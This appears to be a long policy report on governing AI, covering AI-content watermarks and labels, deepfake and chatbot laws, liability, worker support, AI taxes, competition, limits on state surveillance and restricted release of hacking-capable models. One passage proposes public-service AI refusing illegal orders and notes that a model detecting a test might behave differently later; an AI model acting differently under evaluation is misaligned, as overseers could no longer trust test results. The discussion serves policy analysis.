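How the Act treats older systems may matter more than the delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems sold before the new date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without following the new rules. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and then avoid major improvements.

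### How people can tell that AI made something

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself that software can detect but people cannot notice. Google's paper *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes a method that adds one to an image after a model has generated it, so the method works with any image model.

One way to watermark text is to sort words secretly into two equal groups, "green" and "red", and nudge the model towards the green ones. In 200 words, a person would use about 100 green words by chance, while a watermarked model might use 140. Fewer than one human text in 100 million would contain that many. But if someone rewrites half of the words, the count falls to about 120, and about 0.3% of human texts contain at least that many. A university that flagged every essay with 120 or more green words would wrongly accuse about 30 students for every 10,000 honest essays it checked.

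Image watermarks can fail too. *MarkNull* (2026) tested Google's watermark on 20 images and found that it withstood one removal attack but not stronger ones. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that researchers do not yet fully understand how well some watermarks hold up in real use. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the watermark out.

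A signed provenance record is attached to a file and identifies the camera or program that made the file. Its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has since changed the record. The signature does not show that the content is true, since a camera can sign a photo of a staged scene. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot does not copy it and many platforms delete it. The Washington Post posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms, according to its report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. None of the platforms kept the record, and only YouTube gave any sign that AI had made the video.

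Visible labels are what most people see, and platforms often add them after detecting a watermark or record. To test whether platforms add these labels, Indicator, a publication about online deception, posted its own AI-generated images and videos. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) did the same with the output of ten AI tools and had experts look for deepfakes already on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

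| Test | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025, five platforms | 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each |
| Indicator, March 2026, YouTube | About 50% |
| Indicator, March 2026, TikTok | About 33% |
| Indicator, March 2026, Instagram | 14% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, test uploads | 61% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, deepfakes on sensitive topics | 33% |

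The deepfakes in the last row had a median of 160,000 views. Part of the problem is that companies do not read the signals other companies use to mark AI-generated content. According to the press standards body IPTC, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI as AI-generated when LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

With so many gaps in labelling, a missing label is only weak evidence that a person made the content. If a fifth of the videos in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels a third of those, about 14% of the unlabelled videos are AI-made. Wrongly labelling human work as AI-generated can also discredit it. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels.

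### Do labels change what people believe?

Labels can make people more sceptical of true content as well as false content. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the false claims the images illustrated. But participants also became more doubtful of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made images. They seem to have taken the label as a judgement about whether the claim was true, although it only described the image.

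Other studies have found a similar loss of trust in accurate content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) cites research by Altay and Gilardi in which labels made people trust even true headlines less, because readers assumed AI had written the whole text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing AI use lowered trust.

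*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made a text seem less accurate but had limited effects on readers' support for the policy it described or their general concern about misinformation. According to research cited in *Unspectacular Feed*, a label that warns of misleading content discourages sharing better than one that only mentions AI. But the warning requires someone to judge whether the content misleads, which is slower and more open to dispute than noting that AI was used.

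### Duties to mark and label content

Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that offer generative AI must mark its output so that software can identify it as AI-generated. Those who publish deepfakes must label them visibly. AI-written text on matters of public interest must also be labelled visibly, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

A voluntary code explains how to comply. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that the code's drafters found no single marking technique good enough, so signatories must combine at least two where necessary. They should also offer detection tools. In August 2026 Indicator found such tools for only six of thirteen companies, and fooled all but one of the tools. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed the code by 18 November, including Anthropic,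 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which developed Grok, was not on the list.

The duty to label deepfakes does not apply to people who make them for purely personal, non-professional reasons. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this could exempt many social media users, so labelling on social media would depend heavily on the platforms.

China gives platforms a more explicit role. Since September 2025, AI services there have had to add visible labels to content that could mislead people and hidden labels to the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and mark content they suspect is AI-generated. This covers more content than the EU's approach, but false suspicions could discredit more human work, and a state that controls the media could misuse the labels.

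The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, which under this law include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and minors. One remedy the law suggests is to label deepfakes prominently, along with other fakes made without AI. Labels are not strictly compulsory, though the Commission's guidance on elections recommends them for deepfakes.

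The Grok case shows why regulators need to consider models and platforms together. Users had Grok produce sexual images of real people, and X spread them. Hacker and colleagues call this a nearly perfect example of a risk that arises when a company builds a model into a large platform. The 2026 amendments gave the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built into the largest platforms, so one body can now examine both how the model produces such images and how the platform spreads them.

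### Laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots

Lawmakers have had more success with sexual deepfakes than with political ones. The EU's new ban was a response to the Grok scandal, according to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. The ban covers systems intended for making non-consensual sexual deepfakes, and general systems that can easily produce them and lack adequate safeguards. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

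Courts can usually decide a sexual deepfake case by asking whether the person consented. Political deepfakes raise harder questions about truth and satire, and the US Constitution protects much false political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes. The judge ruled that one violated the right to free speech and that the other, which would have made platforms block or label deepfakes, conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts.

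California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, they must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexual content. Users harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

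The requirement to respond to suicidal thoughts is probably more useful than the reminders that a chatbot is a machine, because many people who become attached to one already know that. A child can easily avoid the protections for minors by lying about their age if the company does not check.

### Negligence and strict liability

People who suffer harm can sue even if no law mentions AI. In a negligence case, they have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is owed if

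cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

A company could spend $1 million on a precaution that would eliminate a 1% chance of a loss. If the loss would be $50 million, the expected loss is $500,000, so the company has no duty to take the precaution. If the loss would be $200 million, the expected loss is $2 million, so the company does have a duty. But few AI safeguards eliminate a risk completely. If this one only halved the risk, it would reduce the expected loss in the second case by $1 million, which is what it costs.

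Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. In the $50 million case, it would still skip the precaution, but it would have to compensate the victims. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to limit activities that no precaution makes safe. The main objection is that companies might also withdraw useful products, since they pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

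Both rules work badly when a disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for. If a company worth $1 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected harm is $100 million. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but few insurers could cover such a loss.

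### Proving the cause

Suppose that 100 users of a chatbot would have had a mental health crisis anyway, and that the chatbot causes another 50 crises. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, and the chance that the chatbot caused a randomly chosen victim's crisis is 50 in 150, or 33%. On statistics alone, all 150 victims could lose their lawsuits, and they could win only if the chatbot had more than doubled the number of crises.

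Chat logs can provide better evidence about an individual. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) describes a suit by Bowen Wan's parents over her death. They allege that GPT-4o wrote a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medicine and told her to hide it from her doctors. Chat logs could show what the chatbot advised, but the court would still have to decide whether she would have stopped taking the medicine without that advice.

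It can also be unclear which system caused the harm. If a fraudster cloned a voice with one of five equally popular free tools, each tool has a 20% chance of being the one used. A surviving watermark could identify the tool, which is another reason to require watermarks.

### The main cases

In early rulings, courts have been willing to apply existing law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son proceed, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not produce a final ruling on liability.

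Also in May 2025, a California court let older job applicants join together in pursuing claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against them. When many employers use the same system, the people it harms may find it easier to sue as a group.

OpenAI now faces many lawsuits. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in August 2025 over his suicide. In October 2026 the group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more lawsuits in San Francisco, accusing the company of negligence in a 15-year-old's death and in harm to other users' mental health. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, from 1 December, describes families who are still finding out whether they can hold the company legally responsible.

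Eight state attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, filing separate but coordinated suits on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Many of their claims resemble those that Meta settled in August.

Public lawsuits like these matter most when many people each lose a little. If an AI system overcharges ten million customers by $5 each, the total loss is $50 million, but no customer would pay a lawyer to recover $5. A class action or a state can combine the claims, provided that someone notices the overcharging and the law recognises the loss.

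### Does existing law suffice?

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

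A revised EU law on defective products fills part of the gap. It makes companies strictly liable for defects in software, including AI, that they put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts may presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when this is excessively difficult to prove. The law covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or financial losses on their own, so someone wrongly refused a loan must still rely on other laws.

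In Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm argues that societies can control AI "through normal order", meaning ordinary lawmaking, advocacy and politics. That does not rule out new laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The European Commission holds that existing law gives some protection but not enough, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. The cases give each side some support:

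| Harm | Can existing law reach it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring | Yes | Applicants may not know that AI rejected them |
| Injury to a chatbot user | Often | Proof of cause |
| Small losses to millions | Partly | Someone has to notice and combine the claims |
| Catastrophe | In principle | No company can pay for it |
| Fewer entry-level jobs, lost skills, weaker public trust | Mostly not | No legal injury |

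Existing law is therefore a reasonable basis for dealing with the first three kinds of harm, as long as new rules help victims get evidence. Logs, notices to applicants and the right to an explanation help them do so, so the delay to the EU's high-risk rules also weakens liability law. Catastrophes need to be prevented, because compensation would come too late and be far too small. A graduate who cannot find a first job because employers use AI has usually suffered no wrong that a court could put right.

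## Labour, tax and competition policy

Where courts cannot help, a government can still pay for training, support people's incomes and tax those who gain from automation. It can also stop large AI companies from shutting out rivals, and limit what its own officials do with AI.

### Retraining

Retraining is the most popular of these policies, and its record is mixed. Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises a review of 56 randomised American studies. Offering someone a training place costs about $13,000 and, on average, raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year. The government recovers more than half of its spending through taxes and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly break even overall. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022) found a similar employment gain of 2.6 points across 40 programmes.

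Results look weaker for people who have lost a steady job, the group that matters most here. *Does Federally Funded Job Training Work?* (Andersson, Holzer and colleagues) found moderate gains for adults in two US states but none for these "dislocated" workers. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) describes a national randomised trial that found no clear benefit from training within 30 months. But intensive help from staff raised earnings over that period by 7 to 20%, according to Mathematica, the research firm that ran the trial.

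Thirty months may be too short to judge training, because people earn less while they study. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) compares evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an American programme for people who lost their jobs to imports. One evaluation followed participants for four years and estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per person. A later one found that people who retrained earned $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 in income during the course. The later comparison is also fairer, because some officials approved far more applications than others, so luck partly decided who got help.

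*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analysed 23 million records from the main federal job programme. Only about 5% of participants received training, and 45% returned to the industry they had left. Apprenticeships had the best results but made up 2% of the training, and apprentices may differ from other participants in ways that explain some of their success.

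Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, found that training raised the earnings of workers in AI-exposed occupations by about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because they moved into less exposed work. The comparison group had only received help with job searches, so differences in motivation may explain part of the gain. Workers can also make this move only while other occupations are hiring.

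The most promising courses are sector programmes, in which employers in a growing industry help design the training and hire the graduates. They produce gains several times larger than the average course, but attempts to copy them have often failed. A government could start with the people who need them most. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates that, of the 34.7 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 3.3 million are poorly placed to change jobs.

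### Wage insurance and unemployment benefits

Wage insurance helps people who have to accept a lower-paid job. Under TAA's version, workers aged 50 or over could receive up to half of the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, according to Liberty Street Economics, a New York Federal Reserve blog. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000 a year could get an extra $4,000 a year without having to train.

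Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people just above and just below the age limit for wage insurance. According to Leibenluft, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17% in the first two years, and earnings by $18,000 over four years. The government got back more than it spent. This is some of the best evidence for any of these policies, though it comes from older workers when other jobs were available. If AI displaced millions of people at once, a subsidised worker might only take a job that someone else would have got, and those who found no job would receive nothing.

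Unemployment benefits support people who lose their jobs, but in the United States usually for no more than 26 weeks. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes a draft bill by Senator Ron Wyden that would extend this to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. Under the bill, people displaced by technology could get up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain, and gig workers would get their own allowance. Longer benefits lead some people to stay unemployed longer, but they also give people time to find work that uses their skills.

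TAA's main failure was not reaching most of the people it was meant to help. Applicants had to show that they had lost their jobs because of imports, and officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in the first six years. Imports from China later eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs, yet TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006. Proving that AI caused a layoff would often be even harder. Leibenluft therefore wants most support to go to everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, with extra help for particular harms. This would also avoid giving a lawyer displaced by AI more support than a cleaner whose employer went bankrupt.

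### Layoff notices and AI that helps workers

Advance notice gives people time to look for work and shows governments where jobs are disappearing. New York requires 90 days' notice of large layoffs, according to OnLabor's *How trade displacement history can prepare for AI displacement now*. Since 2025, the state has also asked employers whether AI was a reason. No notice cited AI in the following year, according to Giella's (2026) *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Nationally, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. Some employers may be more willing to cite AI to investors than on a government form.

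California passed a similar law in September 2026, due to take effect in 2027. It will require employers to disclose when AI or other automation caused a layoff but leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Such laws do not capture the clearest change so far, the fall in entry-level employment, because a firm that stops hiring graduates has no layoffs to report. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce, though Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed it by late August (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)).

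Governments could also subsidise AI that makes workers more useful, for example a tool that guides a junior electrician through an unfamiliar repair. It is hard to tell in advance which tools will do this, because the same tool could let a firm train more juniors or manage with fewer experts. Paying for trials in public hospitals and schools, then buying the tools that improve staff's work, would be safer than giving a tax break to any tool that its vendor calls "pro-worker".

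### Taxing automation and sharing the gains

If income moves from workers to the owners of capital, governments that rely on taxing wages lose revenue just as more people need support. They could raise general taxes on profits and other capital income, or tax AI itself. A robot tax applies to machines that replace people, a compute tax to the computing power used to train models, and a token tax to the use of those models.

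Some industry figures show how much a tax on AI use might raise. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in August 2026. Suppose that the whole industry sells three times as much, or $195 billion a year, and that governments add a 10% tax:

revenue = 10% × $195 billion = $19.5 billion

If customers paid the whole tax and demand had an elasticity of 1.5, sales would fall by about 13% and revenue to $16.9 billion. These are worldwide sales, so one country would collect only part of that revenue.

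Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace 15 million Americans over ten years. Retraining 1.5 million of them a year at $13,000 each would use the full $19.5 billion. A basic income of $1,000 a month for about 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, more than sixteen times the industry's assumed sales. A tax on AI could therefore pay for help with a moderate shock today, but a basic income would need a much broader tax or a much larger AI industry.

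Critics dispute the case for such taxes. Cato Institute (2026) rejects the premise that labour's share of income is falling and that the tax system favours capital. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, points out that firms can deduct all their wage costs from taxable profit but can't always do the same for equipment. But firms also pay payroll taxes on wages and none on software. At the usual US employer rate of 7.65%, a $60,000 salary costs an extra $4,590. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggests fixing this imbalance instead of taxing computing, according to PYMNTS. That would avoid the need to define AI.

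A tax on AI could also slow growth. Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that such a tax cannot both sharply reduce AI use and raise a lot of money. Korinek, in *Future tax policy*, offers a partial answer by distinguishing AI that people consume from AI that firms use to produce other things. A tax on a chatbot subscription works much like a sales tax, but a tax on AI that designs medicines would make the medicines more expensive and discourage investment in them.

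Companies might avoid a compute tax by training their models abroad. In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) therefore propose charging the tax when a customer buys the use of a model, because a company can move its data centre more easily than its customers. But a firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers makes no such purchase, so a high tax would push business towards these models. An international token tax, which a British think tank proposed in August (The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026)), would not solve this problem by itself.

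A charge set as a fixed fee per token can quickly become excessive because AI prices fall so fast. If the price of a given quality of AI fell 13-fold in a year, a fee worth 10% of today's price would be 130% of next year's. Charging a percentage of the price avoids this, but sellers could then hide the price of AI inside a subscription to office software.

Public ownership of shares in AI companies is another way to distribute the gains. LPE Project's *What a tax on AI can teach the left* describes the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. The bill builds on a proposal for an equity tax, in which large AI firms give the public a stake. The public would gain if AI made these companies very profitable, and the fund could pay dividends to everyone. But owning a stake would also give the government a reason to protect the companies' profits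 when it regulates them. If competition keeps AI cheap, much of the gain will go to the firms that use it, and only a broader fund or tax would reach those gains.

Cash payments do not seem to make most people stop working. In a three-year trial by the nonprofit OpenResearch, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that received $50 a month. The trial could not test what happens when everyone gets the money and higher taxes pay for it.

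### Keeping markets open

Competition authorities can block mergers, but AI companies often gain influence over one another without merging. A cloud company may invest billions in an AI developer, which then spends much of the money on that company's cloud services. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission warned that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give investors sensitive information about rivals. In March 2025, Britain's competition authority decided it could not investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. Laws could close this gap by requiring companies to report large partnerships and letting authorities review exclusive terms.

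Courts and regulators have had more success with rules on access. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine or its Gemini assistant, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. In February 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had broken competition law by excluding rival AI assistants from WhatsApp. Acting early matters in such cases because a rival that loses access for three years may go out of business before the ruling.

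Rules on switching make it cheaper for customers to leave a supplier. Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, cloud companies must help customers move their data and, from January 2027, may not charge them for switching. Customers would still have to retrain staff and retest their software. Britain's competition authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched each year, and in July 2025 it recommended a closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft.

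Public computing capacity can support universities and small firms that cannot afford their own. The EU wants to raise €20 billion for up to five large AI computing centres. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, so these centres are more likely to support research and specialised models than to create a lasting rival at the frontier. They would also buy most of their chips from the same few suppliers. None of these policies does much to reduce concentration in chip manufacturing, the most concentrated part of the industry.

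### Limits on the state

More competition would not stop a government from misusing AI. The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. Even then, police generally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Act does not cover national security, where some of the most intrusive surveillance takes place.

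Requiring a judge to approve surveillance of each person restores a limit that staff shortages used to impose. If officials wanted AI to read the messages of a million people and a judge spent half an hour on each request, the approvals would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 judges working full-time for a year. This protection fails if officials can buy the same data from a broker without a warrant, so the law has to cover purchases too.

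Governments can also attach conditions when they buy AI. US federal rules from April 2025 require agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and provide human oversight, though they exempt national security systems. Suppliers can set conditions too. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI soon signed its own agreement with the department. A single company can therefore do little to restrain a government that has other suppliers, but a law can bind the government whichever supplier it uses.

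Legislatures can enforce such laws through their control of budgets, but they need to know what agencies are doing. They could require a register of AI systems, secure logs of the instructions officials give those systems, and inspectors who can read the logs without a minister's permission. A committee with security clearance could inspect secret programmes.

Some legal scholars also want AI in public service to refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers must. If a leader told a system to delete one district's votes, it would refuse, record the order and alert an independent body. This would replace part of the check human officials provide. But many orders are neither clearly legal nor clearly illegal, and a system that refused too often would give its developer power over an elected government. A sensible rule would limit refusals to flagrant cases and make the system follow court rulings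 in all others. Inspectors could test this with simulated orders before the government uses the system, although a model that detects the test might behave differently later. The rule also would not help if a government first changed the law to make such orders legal.

### Acting now or preparing triggers

As of July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). Large new programmes might therefore waste money on a problem that never arises, or help the wrong people. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted policies that adapt as the effects become clear. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty is no excuse for not helping workers now. The early years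 of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) support this second view, because they show that a programme can exist on paper for years before it helps anyone.

Automatic triggers are a compromise in which a legislature agrees on a measure in advance, and the measure starts when an indicator crosses a set level and ends when it falls back. This saves months of debate during a crisis and costs little if the crisis never comes. For unemployment benefits, it matters little if an ordinary recession sets off the trigger, because people need the help however they lost their jobs.

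The level is harder to choose. Roughly, the number of extra people out of work at any time is

extra unemployed = people displaced per month × months each spends out of work

Suppose the labour force is 170 million, unemployment starts at 4.5%, and AI displaces Goldman's 15 million people over either ten years or two:

| Period | Displaced per month | Months out of work | Extra unemployed | Unemployment rate |
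|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 125,000 | 6 | 0.75 million | 4.9% |
| Two years | 625,000 | 6 | 3.75 million | 6.7% |
| Two years | 625,000 | 12 | 7.5 million | 8.9% |

Only the last case would reach the 8.5% threshold in Wyden's bill. If the threshold refers to the national unemployment rate, the American recessions of 1990–91 and 2001 would not have reached it either. A lower threshold, with benefits extended in steps, would provide help sooner.

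The general unemployment rate can also miss harm to one group, such as young people who settle for worse jobs. Better triggers might include long-term unemployment and the employment of young people in exposed occupations. For a tax on capital, labour's share of national income would be a more relevant trigger, though statisticians revise it often and causes other than AI can move it. An independent statistics office should publish these figures, so that a government cannot avoid a payment by changing a definition.

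Triggers work much better for benefits and taxes than for limits on power. No agreed indicator shows that surveillance has gone too far, and a government that has already weakened the courts could ignore the trigger. A dominant company could lobby against a rule before it took effect. These limits therefore have to be in force early, while courts, legislatures and rival firms are still strong enough to defend them. Worker support can grow later, provided the offices, data and payment systems already exist.

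## Restricting AI, strengthening society, and keeping rules up to date

A society has to prepare for a dangerous AI capability before criminals obtain it, whereas extra unemployment benefits can start once people lose their jobs. It can restrict who can build or obtain the capability, through licences for developers, staged release to selected users, controls on chips, or a ban on AI above some level. Or it can build resilience by strengthening its defences, on the assumption that the capability will spread anyway.

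### The case for resilience

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting AI, an approach they call nonproliferation. Many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and the cost of training a model of a given quality keeps falling. A licensing authority would therefore have to watch more and more developers, including some who ignore it, and would need increasingly harsh powers.

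They also consider restriction brittle. A society that relies on keeping a model out of the wrong hands has little protection left once someone steals the model or trains a similar one. Licences also reduce the number of suppliers, which concentrates power and leaves more products with the same weaknesses. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms could target a huge number of machines at once because so many ran Microsoft Windows. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their researchers have the deep access that safety research requires.

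Instead, Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to hire more technical experts, prepare defences such as early-warning systems, and protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. They think these measures are worth taking however AI develops. They also favour open-weight releases, more competition, and several regulators rather than one, but concede that these could make a superhuman AI harder to control.

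*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, adds an economic argument for resilience. It argues that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, so countries should compete on their gains from AI minus their losses from accidents. A country that gains $400 billion a year from AI and loses $50 billion to accidents does better than one that gains $500 billion and loses $200 billion. Resilience can therefore benefit a country even if its rivals do nothing to build their own.

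### Harms that nobody can undo

Unlike damage to a hacked payment system, deaths from an engineered virus cannot be reversed. For irreversible harms, the number of people able to cause them matters a great deal. If each such person had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1% with 100 people and 63% with 10,000. Defences that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts would bring the second figure back down to 1%. Resilience can therefore in principle reduce risk as much as restriction, but only if defences that effective exist.

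Narayanan and Kapoor reply that information about bioweapons is already online, and that limiting access to dangerous materials and equipment works whether or not AI helped the attacker. This is a good argument for checking who orders such materials. But these checks are also restrictions, on laboratories instead of models, and they would fail if AI helped someone find a way to make a weapon with only ordinary supplies.

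In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept that humanity could probably survive mass unemployment, cyberattacks and even new biological weapons. They want a ban because they think a superhuman AI with the wrong goals could permanently take power away from people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an AI is coming. The two sides could therefore agree on most defences against hackers and still disagree completely about a ban.

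### Project Glasswing

Restriction can also give defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software so they could fix their code before attackers had anything similar.

The model was very good at finding flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the partners found more than ten thousand serious ones in about a month. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. People could not keep up with the results:

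| Serious flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. If 62% of the 6,202 flaws are serious, as in the checked sample, there are nearly 3,900 to fix. Fixing them in six months would take about 150 fixes a week. If the first 75 fixes took six weeks, the pace was about 12 a week.

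The security expert Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised the small number of fixes and Anthropic's refusal to release details. Anthropic had a reason to withhold them, since describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and many maintainers were still within the 90 days they usually get to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it. But outsiders could not check Anthropic's claims in the meantime. Organisations with paid staff did much better. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it planned to move its support from finding flaws towards fixing them.

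Restricting a model to selected defenders also leaves other defenders without it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complains that defenders were denied the strongest model just as attackers gained good open-weight ones. Anthropic has since given more security teams access to its most powerful models, in several tiers, according to iTnews' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

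On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. The purpose was again to buy time for defence. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that access had to stay closed until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

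The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, but can reimpose it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". A hospital in Spain that depended on Fable 5 would have lost it overnight because of a decision in Washington. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about concentrated control, though the same power would be very useful if a model really were dangerous.

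### What open-weight models change

No government can switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the four to seven months by which open-weight models lag closed ones as time for defenders to prepare.

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, but delayed publishing its weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Glasswing's head start in finding flaws therefore lasted only about four months. GLM-5.3 was weaker at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% against Mythos 5's 78.0%. Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 and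 found its safeguards weak, according to Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026).

Other evidence is less alarming. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes American and British government tests from July in which the open-weight Kimi K3 failed to run arbitrary code on a target in any of 41 tasks. The best closed models succeeded in an average of 20. Attackers may therefore have to wait longer for help with exploiting flaws than with finding them.

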